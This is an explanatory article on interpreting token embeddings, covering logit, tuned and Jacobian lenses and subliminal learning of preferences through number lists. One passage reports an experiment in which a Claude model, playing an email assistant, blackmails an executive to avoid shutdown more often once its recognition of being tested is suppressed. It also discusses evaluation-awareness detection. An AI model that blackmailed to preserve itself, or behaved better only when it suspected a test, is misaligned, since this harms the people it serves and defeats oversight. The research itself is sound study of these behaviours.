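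Rare tokens can't fully explain the high cosine similarity between hidden states. Godey and colleagues found high average cosines in models that read and write single characters or bytes, and these models have no long list of rare tokens. Speech models and some vision models had high average cosines in every layer. The researchers suspect that the attention mechanism itself is a cause, partly because even an untrained transformer layer raised the average cosine slightly.

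### A few dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, u_i·v_i / (|u||v|), so a single dimension with very large values can determine most of the score. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions had an average value of 180, while the others were near zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large dimension accounts for about 99% of the squared length, so even two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

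When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that dimension, the remaining cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones, so the full cosine had been measuring that dimension almost entirely. They also set individual dimensions to zero and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. The predictions did not depend mainly on the dimensions that dominated the cosine, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

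A similarity score can mislead when one dimension dominates the cosine, which is mostly a problem for hidden states. In the token embedding tables of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, removing the top dimension left 99.9% of the variation in cosines intact. In RoBERTa's table the figure was 81%, so token embeddings are still worth checking for this problem.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures across 19 models and 7 datasets to find when the choice of measure matters. The embeddings were of whole sentences, so the results apply to token embedding tables only by analogy. The share of total variance in the single most variable dimension was the useful diagnostic. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the datasets' similarity labels. In the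 other nine, the gain was 0.055. The best alternative for those nine compares the order of the vectors' entries and ignores their sizes, so a huge entry affects the score only through its rank.

Parupudi then removed the dominant directions. Cosine recovered most of its lost accuracy in the nine affected models, and the advantage of the other measures nearly vanished. Parupudi acknowledges that this isn't a clean causal test, because removing those directions also removes whatever else they contain. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective and still had a dominant dimension. This bears on Bouhsine's proposal, because training for cosine may make the scores well defined without making cosine the best measure.

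### Common and rare tokens

Token frequency also leaves a mark on output embeddings. Average the logarithm of the softmax over many contexts, and the result is

average log P(v) = w_v · (average h) − constant

where the constant is the same for every token. The average hidden state is therefore a direction along which output embeddings are ordered by how likely their tokens typically are. For one token to be typically a million times as likely as another, its dot product with the average h must be about 13.8 higher. Cho and colleagues derive their linear formula for average probability in roughly this way.

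They also found that only a few directions correlate strongly with average probability. Nearly all of these are among the table's top principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most and which therefore most influence cosine similarity. Output embeddings start to encode corpus frequency very early in training, before the model's weights show any obvious convergence. Two tokens can thus look similar partly because they are equally rare. Subtracting the average embedding doesn't fix this, since the frequency component differs from token to token.

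Similarity scores are most misleading for tokens that hardly occur in training. In an untied model, the input embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its random starting direction, so its cosine with nearly every other input embedding is close to zero. Its output embedding gets only the updates that all unused tokens get, so it can look similar to theirs. Neither score reflects how the token is used. The odd neighbours of "ussed" in GPT-2-medium may be an example, but that model is tied, and confirming this would require token counts from its training data.

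### Checks before interpreting a score

The easiest way to check a similarity score is to see where it falls among the cosine similarities of a few thousand random token pairs from the same embedding table. This corrects for a high average similarity, but not for whatever causes that average to be high.

Centring, or subtracting the average embedding from each one, removes the shared component. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the vocabulary, which keeps a few large dimensions from dominating. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines between hidden states agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after standardising. For output embeddings, standardising also cancels both an added vector and the gain, so folded and unfolded tables give the same standardised cosines. Whitening cancels every A, but it magnifies directions in which the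 embeddings barely vary, which may be mostly noise.

The comparison pairs should match the pair under study in token frequency. If two rare drug names have a cosine of 0.4, the relevant baseline is the cosine between other pairs of equally rare tokens. Where the training counts aren't public, the model's average token probabilities over a sample of text can be used instead. Tokens that never occurred in training should be left out. In an untied model, a nearly zero input embedding is a good sign that a token is one of these.

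A score can also avoid the choice of geometry. Yao and colleagues define such a score for the vectors that attention compares, and the same idea works for output embeddings. The score for two tokens is then the root mean square of the log-odds between them when the model is run on many texts. Over the pet and garage sentences, it is 0.2 for "cat" and "kitten" and 2 for "cat" and "car", whatever A is. It takes more computation than a cosine and depends on the choice of texts.

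For any similarity measure, researchers should report the embedding table they used, whether they folded in the gain, how they centred or rescaled the vectors, and the baseline. A short description could be enough, such as "cosine 0.41, standardised output embeddings, higher than 99% of frequency-matched pairs".

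## Can internal states be read by comparing them with token embeddings?

Hidden states from earlier layers are the same length as the final one, so an analyst can compare them with the output embeddings and get a ranked list of tokens for any layer. Researchers use these lists to follow how a model arrives at its prediction. But a list may misrepresent what the hidden state contains, and even an accurate list may reflect information that the model doesn't use.

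### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named it the logit lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one position after one of the layers.
2. Apply the final normalisation to it, as if no layers remained.
3. Multiply the result by the output embeddings to get a logit for every token, and apply softmax.
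4. List the tokens with the highest probabilities.

In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, the top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, and then good guesses. After "model with 175", for example, some layers gave "million", though the final prediction was a comma. The post mainly claimed that the layers' token distributions gradually approach the final one and often get close to it long before the last layer. More speculatively, nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 turns its input into predictions almost at once and then refines them.

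The post also cautions that hidden states probably contain information that no list of tokens would show. This fits one of its examples, in which a phrase ending in "plasma" occurred twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the list only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere, but the lens showed little sign of it at the position where the model had to predict it.

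### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final hidden state is the sum of the input embedding and everything the layers have added, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Every logit therefore splits into one contribution per component, a calculation known as direct logit attribution. Suppose the invented model from the pet sentence reaches its final state of (2, 1) like this:

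| Component | Vector added | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "car" | Log-odds of "cat" against "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Attention step | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feed-forward step | (1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The logit lens would rank "car" first after each of the first two components and "cat" first after the third. Attribution assigns this change to the feed-forward step. The log-odds column is the safest to interpret, because adding the same vector to every output embedding can change the logits but not the log-odds. In a real model, the analyst also has to hold the scaling in the final normalisation fixed, because it depends on all the components together.

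The attention step has a direct effect of 0 in this table, but it can still change the prediction through the feed-forward step. Suppose the feed-forward step adds its vector only when the running vector contains (0.5, 0). If we delete the attention step, the feed-forward contribution disappears too, the final state is (0.5, −0.5), and "car" beats "cat". The attention step's total effect is 3. Direct logit attribution misses every effect that passes through a later component, which can be most of the effects in a model with dozens of layers. To find these effects, researchers have to change a component's output and run the rest of the model.

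### When earlier layers use other coordinates

The logit lens relies on a direction having the same meaning in every layer. Suppose an earlier layer of the invented model stores the state (2, 1) turned by 90 degrees, as (1, −2), and a later layer turns it back. No information is lost, and the model still predicts "cat". But the lens, applied to the turned state, gives "car" a logit of 3 and "cat" a logit of −1, so it gives a high probability to the wrong word.

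nostalgebraist raised this possibility and gave two reasons why GPT-2 seems to avoid it. Layers that only add to a vector can easily leave its coordinates alone, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. These are tendencies, though, and some models don't follow them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens often just returned the token the model had read last, in more than half of the layers.

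They also found that the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the lens's distributions and the model's final distributions over many texts, then measured the gap between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. A surprising word at the top of a logit lens list may therefore appear there for almost any prompt, which is easy to check by running a few unrelated prompts.

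### The tuned lens

To correct for these problems, Belrose and colleagues train a small adjustment for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer (in the example above, it would rotate the state back by 90 degrees). The vector b approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to make the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had far less bias.

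A trained correction could add information that the hidden state doesn't contain. Belrose and colleagues reply to this concern that they train the lens to match the model's output rather than to predict the correct next token. They argue that training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks, and that the lens can't become a better language model than the one under study.

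This answers only half of the worry, because the model may not work something out until later layers. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Halfway through the model, the hidden state may represent France but not Paris. Since such states nearly always lead to "Paris", a correction trained to match the final output can rank "Paris" first too early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports this pattern in Anthropic's Claude models. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step, and the paper found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

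The tuned lens has passed a causal test. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in a hidden state that most affected the lens's output, erased each one, and measured how much the model's own output changed. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that affected the lens's output also affected the model's. So the lens uses information that the model also uses. The test doesn't show that the model has already selected the lens's top-ranked word at that layer.

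The tuned lens can also be useful without explaining anything. Belrose and colleagues used its layer-by-layer probabilities to detect prompts containing an inserted malicious instruction, and detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a method that measured distances between hidden states, without translating them into tokens, did better on two tasks and worse on only one.

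### A test of nearest-token reading

It is hard to tell whether a list of tokens describes a hidden state correctly, because nobody knows independently what the state represents. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by studying continuous prompts, whose function they knew. A continuous prompt is a sequence of vectors that replaces a written instruction. Training adjusts the vectors directly until a frozen model performs some task, so they don't have to match any token's embedding. Researchers commonly interpret them by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

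The researchers asked whether a prompt could perform one task while its nearest tokens spelled out something else. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an added penalty for moving away from the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 texts had nothing to do with the tasks: 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. For each text, they also trained a prompt of the same length without the penalty. The results are averages over all the texts and three training runs:

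| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt for rating film reviews matched, token for token, a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. Prompts that correctly described their task did no better than unrelated ones, and both had an average loss of about 1.5%. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Only very short prompts, of about four tokens, were hard to match to a given text, with an overlap below 60%.

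Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and that a deep model can respond very differently to small differences among them. The result is fairly strong evidence against interpreting learned prompts by their nearest tokens, but weaker evidence about ordinary hidden states, because the researchers deliberately searched for misleading vectors. It proves that a vector's nearest token need not describe what the vector does, but not how often such mismatches occur in normal use.

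### Reading a state by its effects

Gurnee and colleagues therefore name a direction by what it makes the model say. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a hidden state at some layer and calculates how a tiny change to it would alter the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then compute

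J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · LN(J·h))

If J leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the J-lens converts an earlier layer's coordinates into the final layer's, but it derives the conversion from how the model responds to changes, whereas the tuned lens is fitted to the model's output. Neel Nanda, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), thinks this is why the J-lens doesn't skip ahead from "France" to "Paris", since a tiny change to "France" is too small to set off the further processing that produces "Paris".

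The J-lens and the logit lens differ mainly in earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on the model Minerva-7B. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens listed several painters at 16% of the model's depth, while the logit lens listed nothing related. From 64% of the depth onwards, the two were almost indistinguishable.

J-lens lists also need careful interpretation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive that a list amounts to an expectation about the model's near-future outputs, so the top words are those that the state tends to make the model produce soon, averaged over many contexts. The lens can name only concepts with single-token names, and Gurnee and colleagues found its lists mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Reconstructing a hidden state from a few J-lens directions never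 captured more than 10% of the state's variance.

The lists do reveal intermediate steps, however. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order across the layers. To test whether the model uses such steps, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two J-lens directions inside the hidden states. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

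The "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8". To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model, as it should if the model works out the animal first. Nanda finds this convincing overall, though the two swaps worked about equally well in some of the prompts he examined on Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Readable information and used information

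The same kind of swap shows that a model may not use a word even when that word tops the list. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, set it different tasks, and exchanged, for example, "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. In a related experiment, they swapped numbers while the model dealt with the length of a line of text.

| Task | Does the J-lens show the relevant word or number? | Does the output follow the swap? |
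|---|---|---|
| Name the language, or an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage, or detect a change of language | Yes | Almost never |
| State the length of the line | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines at the right width | No | No |

When "French" was swapped in, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez but kept writing fluent Spanish. It must have used some information about the language other than what the lens displayed. In line breaking, the model has to track the line's length in some form, but no numbers appeared in the lists. A token list can therefore include information that the task doesn't depend on and omit information the task requires. The samples were small, with eight passages for languages and eleven for line lengths, but the differences were large.

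The intervention also has to suit the claim being tested. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added J-lens directions to the hidden states of 19 open models, about halfway through the layers. In 18 of them, for at least 92% of the words tested, adding a word's direction made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates. This confirms that the directions can push a word into the output, but it doesn't show that the model relied on them before they were added. To show that, researchers have to remove or exchange something already present in the hidden states.

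Even when removing directions from a model's internal state changes its behaviour, the reason can be ambiguous. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda points out that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would change everything it wrote afterwards. In both explanations the removal caused the blackmail, but only the first depends on what the model had recognised before it started writing.

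How well the J-lens works as a detector depends heavily on which words the analyst looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to predict when a specially trained model would produce a marker associated with awareness of being tested. Anthropic's version of the readout had a median score of 0.531 across four benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but the score on one benchmark was still close to chance.

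## Can similar embeddings explain why an unrelated token becomes likely?

Further training sometimes makes a model favour a word that has no visible connection to the new training text. One proposed explanation is that the word's embedding is similar to those of tokens in that text, so training on those tokens raises the word's logit too. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference, such as one for owls, from lists of numbers.

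### A preference learned from numbers

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and other open models. It has four steps:

1. Give a model, the "teacher", a standing instruction that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
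3. Train a second copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student whose lists came from a model without the instruction.

The effect is real, but it varies by animal and by model. Students of Qwen teachers that loved eagles, pandas or phoenixes came to prefer those animals too, but students of Qwen teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any preference.

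A biased teacher's lists hardly differ from control lists. A simple classifier that tried to tell them apart scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The student must therefore be learning from a slight difference spread over thousands of lists.

### More tokens than dimensions

The embedding explanation starts from the softmax bottleneck, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described. A model has far more tokens than the number of entries, d, in each output embedding. At most d output embeddings can be linearly independent, and every other one is a weighted sum of those. A token's logit is the dot product of its output embedding and the hidden state, so if its embedding is a weighted sum of other tokens' embeddings, its logit is the same weighted sum of their logits in every context.

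The invented model with three tokens and two dimensions already has this problem. The output embedding of "kitten", (1, 0.8), equals 0.9 times that of "cat" plus 0.1 times that of "car", so

logit of "kitten" = 0.9 × logit of "cat" + 0.1 × logit of "car"

After the pet sentence, this gives 2.7 + 0.1 = 2.8, as before. Any hidden state that raises the logit of "cat" by 10 and leaves the logit of "car" unchanged also raises the logit of "kitten" by 9.

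The 2017 paper proves a formal version of this. Let A be a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of A is the largest number of rows that can be picked so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however well it is trained. But *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that with two or more dimensions, a model can still put the right token first and match its probability arbitrarily closely. The errors can therefore be confined to less likely tokens, such as a number after a question about animals.

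The bottleneck forces some logits to move together, but "owl" need not move with any particular number. Commenters on *It's Owl in the Numbers*, which proposed the explanation, raised this objection. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the vectors for two given tokens need not overlap much, even when there are fewer dimensions than tokens.

A small overlap could still matter over thousands of lists. Suppose the hidden state moves along the output embedding of "owl" just far enough to raise its logit by Δ. The logit of another token v then rises by

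Δ × cos θ × |w_v| / |w_owl|

where θ is the angle between the two output embeddings. With equal lengths, a cosine of 0.05 and Δ = 10, the increase is 0.5. That makes v about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token at right angles to "owl". While the teacher is writing numbers, "owl" stays very improbable, so the result would be a list with slightly more of certain numbers.

In an answer about animals, a higher logit for "owl" increases the softmax denominator, which lowers a number's probability unless the number's own logit rises enough to compensate. If "owl" goes from 1% to 90%, the other tokens together fall from 99% to 10%, roughly a tenfold cut. Under the same assumptions, a number would need a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with "owl" to keep its original probability. With a lower similarity, it can still become more likely relative to other numbers, but its own probability falls.

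### Token entanglement

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. They propose that a teacher model's preference for owls raises the probability of "owl" even while the model writes numbers, so numbers entangled with "owl" appear more often in its lists. Training a student model on those lists then raises the probability of "owl" in the student.

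To find entangled numbers, they told a model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability in the output distribution. For owls, this was "087". They then reversed the test on Qwen2.5-7B, without any training. When they told the model to love the number 087, "owl" became one of its five most likely answers, having started at a probability of 1%. The prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

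Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7 of the 18 in the original study. Both methods worked for some animals (bear, cat, penguin) and failed for some others (bull, dog, lion), which Zur and colleagues take as a sign of a common mechanism. They also counted numbers in the original training lists and found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were more frequent in that animal's lists than in the lists for other animals. This can be consistent with the classifier's near-chance score, because a difference in frequency can be too small to detect in a single list and still show up in a count over all of them.

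Since entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, Zur and colleagues also filtered out unlikely tokens when the teacher wrote its lists. In GPT-4.1 nano, allowing only tokens with a probability above 5% cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. The filter removes every unlikely token, entangled or not, so the drop is consistent with entanglement but could have another cause. The remaining 28% must come from something else or from entangled tokens with probabilities above 5%.

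### Does "23" have anything to do with the embedding of "cat"?

None of these experiments measured the similarity of two embeddings. A commenter on the post asked for that measurement and for a test of whether removing the "owl" direction from the embedding of "087" would weaken the link.

The test with "23" is also a poor match for the theory. The number is in the prompt, so it enters through input embeddings and affects "cat" at a later position, after many layers. The bottleneck concerns output embeddings competing at the same position. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also reports that two-digit numbers take up two tokens in its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. If so, "23" has no output embedding of its own in that model to compare with that of "cat", only the embeddings for the digits 2 and 3, which the model also uses for 32.

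The link between an animal and a number may also be a selection effect, because a search over hundreds of candidates always ranks some number first, even if the animal shifts all numbers up or down by similar amounts. An informal one-night replication on Llama 3.2 1B found roughly this pattern. It also used the logit lens, which turns intermediate hidden states into token scores, and found that telling the model to love an animal raised that animal's logit progressively across the layers, while the logits of its supposedly entangled numbers stayed nearly flat. The replication covered ten animals and trained no student models, so it is at most a reason to investigate further.

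### The same embeddings with different behaviour

If fixed embeddings were enough to link a number to an animal, two models with nearly the same embeddings should both show the link. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose output embeddings have a correlation of 0.979. They told each model to love various numbers. In the instruction-tuned model, 18 of 20 animals became more likely with at least one of the numbers, compared with 1 of 20 in the base model.

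Chauhan and Shah acknowledge that the comparison can be read another way, because a base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction. They suggest repeating the test with a neutral sentence such as "the number is 23". Their baseline was an empty prompt, so some of the increase could come from the word "love" rather than the number. But on either reading, similar output embeddings alone did not produce the effect.

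Training results also support this. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. They corrected only the attention and feed-forward weights, so the output embeddings never changed. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the evaluation used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

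The cosine similarity between any two tokens was the same in both evaluations, so it can't explain the difference in results. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the preference largely disappeared. Transfer also depended on the size of the correction, and there was no transfer when they trained all the weights.

### Tokens on which teachers disagree

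In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in particular positions of the training lists. Suppose a list continues "412, 53" and an owl-loving teacher would write 6 next, while a cat-loving teacher would write 7. They call the token at that position a divergence token. Teachers with different preferences diverge at only about 5 to 18% of positions. The student trains on one teacher's lists, and the other teachers are used only to locate these positions.

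To test whether these tokens matter, Schrodi and colleagues changed which positions counted towards the student's training loss. The preference still transferred when they counted only the divergence tokens, but there was little or no transfer when they counted only the remaining tokens, which are the large majority. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between number frequencies and preferences.

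If particular numbers transmit the preference, shuffling the numbers should leave transfer intact. The original study tried this and transfer fell drastically, as a comment on *It's Owl in the Numbers* notes. Shuffling numbers across all of a teacher's lists doesn't change how often each number appears, so frequencies alone can't explain most of the effect.

If entangled numbers cause the transfer, removing them should weaken it. If the student instead learns from the many small probabilities that sampling reveals, transfer should weaken when the teacher always writes its most likely token, because improbable tokens then never appear. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* concludes from controlled experiments that transfer needs neither global entanglement nor leakage of these small probabilities through sampling. Similarly, Nief and colleagues found that transfer for cats was strongest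 when the teacher always chose its most likely token. More random sampling worked better for eagles, however, and they suspect that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Divergence tokens show where in the lists the signal is, but not why a preference for owls would make a model write a 6 instead of a 7, or why learning to write the 6 would lead to a preference for owls. Overlap between embeddings could be part of the explanation in some cases. Schrodi and colleagues reject "global" entanglement, a fixed link between two tokens, which leaves open the possibility of links that exist only in certain contexts. Such links would have to come from the model's layers, because the output embeddings are the same in every context. This is consistent with their experiments, in which training a single early layer was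 enough for transfer.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) studied the transfer of a preference for an answer letter in multiple-choice questions, and found signs that both divergence tokens and entanglement were involved in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking the divergence tokens cut the transfer by a factor of four, to within noise, but the geometry of entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

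### Similarity predicts less in a larger model

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, did measure the cosines. The study used prompts only, with 18 animals and the 1,110 numbers that are single tokens in Llama 3.1, and compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of that model. It kept apart four things that people might mean by a link between an animal and a number:

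| Measurement | 8B | 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do numbers favoured by the animal prompt also favour the animal? | 0.109 | 0.085 | Unclear |
| Does the cosine of the output embeddings predict the animal's score? | 0.188 | 0.108 | Lower |
| Does a logit-lens reading predict the animal's score? | 0.259 | 0.269 | Unclear |
| Does a swapped hidden state control the animal's score? | 0.254 | 0.540 | Higher |

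The first two rows are average correlations. A correlation of 0.188 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation, and one of 0.108 for about 1.2%, so the cosine was a weak predictor even in the smaller model. The average fell by 0.080 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.127), and the correlation fell for 14 of the 18 animals.

Velmurugan also checked whether cosines with the right animal predicted more than cosines with the other 17. The advantage was 0.155 in the 8B model but only 0.046 in the 70B model. More than half of the larger model's already small correlation would therefore also appear with the wrong animals. Perhaps some numbers are closer to animal words in general.

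The last two rows average over the model's layers. For the fourth row, Velmurugan ran the model on two prompts that named different numbers, copied the hidden state just before the answer from the first run into the second, and let the model finish. If the animal's score then follows the number in the first prompt, the copied state controls it. A coefficient of 1 means full control and 0 means none.

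Halfway through the layers, the coefficient was 0.038 in the 8B model and 0.773 in the 70B model. The difference isn't just a matter of the larger model having more layers left to run, because with exactly eight layers remaining the coefficients were still 0.592 and 0.948. Control over depth increased for all 18 animals. As checks, randomly reassigned donors had almost no influence, and copying a state into its own run changed nothing. (Velmurugan replaced the first method of calculating control after it failed a check of this kind, but did so before collecting any results from the 70B model.)

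In the larger model, the prompt's number has mostly had its effect on the answer position by halfway through the layers, long before the model uses the output embeddings. The swap replaces the whole hidden state, so it can't show which part of the state matters or how the earlier layers produced it. But the cosine became a worse predictor while the hidden state began to control the answer earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both reflect a single quantity, entanglement.

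### A false link from the length of numbers

Llama 3.1 stores "087" as one token, but the Qwen3 models split it into three. The log-probability of the whole number is then the sum of three terms, one for each digit given the digits before it. Velmurugan repeated the first measurement in two small Qwen3 models with different ways of scoring the numbers:

| Score for each number | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
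|---|---|---|
| Sum over digits, three-digit numbers only | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| Sum over digits, all lengths together | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Average per digit, all lengths together | 0.097 | 0.233 |
| Average per digit, adjusted for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The link is positive only when log-probabilities are averaged per digit and numbers of all lengths are pooled, and it comes from length. Suppose the first digit of a number has a log-probability of −12 after "My favorite animal is the", where a number is very unlikely, and each further digit has −2, because a number has already started. The sums for one, two and three digits are −12, −14 and −16, but the averages are −12, −7 and about −5.3, so averaging makes the longest numbers look the most likely. If prompts with longer numbers also give the animals higher scores, a correlation appears even when no particular number is linked to any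 animal.

The correct scores didn't reproduce the positive association found in Llama with single tokens. The splitting of numbers into several tokens may explain this, but so may the differences between the Qwen3 models and Llama in size, architecture and training data. Comparisons of multi-token words or numbers should hold length constant.

### What similarity still explains

Velmurugan's experiments involve no training, so they can't show why student models acquire preferences. In a separate comparison with published training results for 16 animals, the cosine measure had a rank correlation of 0.56, which is suggestive but did not meet the study's threshold after correction for multiple tests. Control by the swapped state had a correlation of only 0.11. A measure based on steering vectors was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77.

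Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work in which such a vector closely approximates the effect of the teacher's system prompt, and the student acquires the preference by learning a similar vector during training. On this account, a direction that affects both kinds of output connects owls and numbers, so their tokens don't need similar embeddings.

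Zhao and Zhong compared the two accounts. They took 30 preferences at a time, such as 30 colours, and measured how much training on each teacher's output raised the likelihood of every possible answer in its student. Across twelve settings with Qwen2.5-7B, measures based on entangled numbers or tokens had correlations between −0.13 and 0.44 with these changes. The changes produced by adding the teacher's prompt vector to an untrained student had correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. The entanglement measures did somewhat better when the training data consisted of single tokens instead of two-digit numbers, as expected if part of the effect goes through individual output embeddings. These results are still correlations, and the entanglement measures came from the model's behaviour and steering vectors, not from cosines between token embeddings.

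The students also often learned a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. In about 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. A broader direction for greenish colours might predict this, but a link between one number and one colour word would not.

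The best causal evidence that output embeddings matter comes from preferences for a single token. Madl (2026) found in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that such a preference could spread through tokens with similar output embeddings, and that removing the alignment between these embeddings removed the effect. The embeddings are part of the cause here because training raises the logits of a token's neighbours, and the token's own logit rises with them.

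Overlapping output embeddings can make some tokens' logits rise together, and this can transfer a single-token preference from teacher to student. But the overlap does not explain subliminal learning in general, because transfer can occur without a fixed link between tokens, and can appear or disappear when the system prompt changes, even though every embedding stays the same.

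## How is the certainty of an output measured?

The similarity of two embeddings is fixed once training ends, but certainty changes with every prompt and every new token. Researchers calculate certainty with many formulas. Each formula leaves out part of the distribution, so two standard ones can rank two outputs in opposite orders of certainty.

### Measures for a single token

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and, after "Elephants are very", gives "big" a probability of 0.40, "large" 0.35, "huge" 0.15 and "small" 0.10. In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

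| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p₁ | 0.40 | How the other 0.60 is divided |
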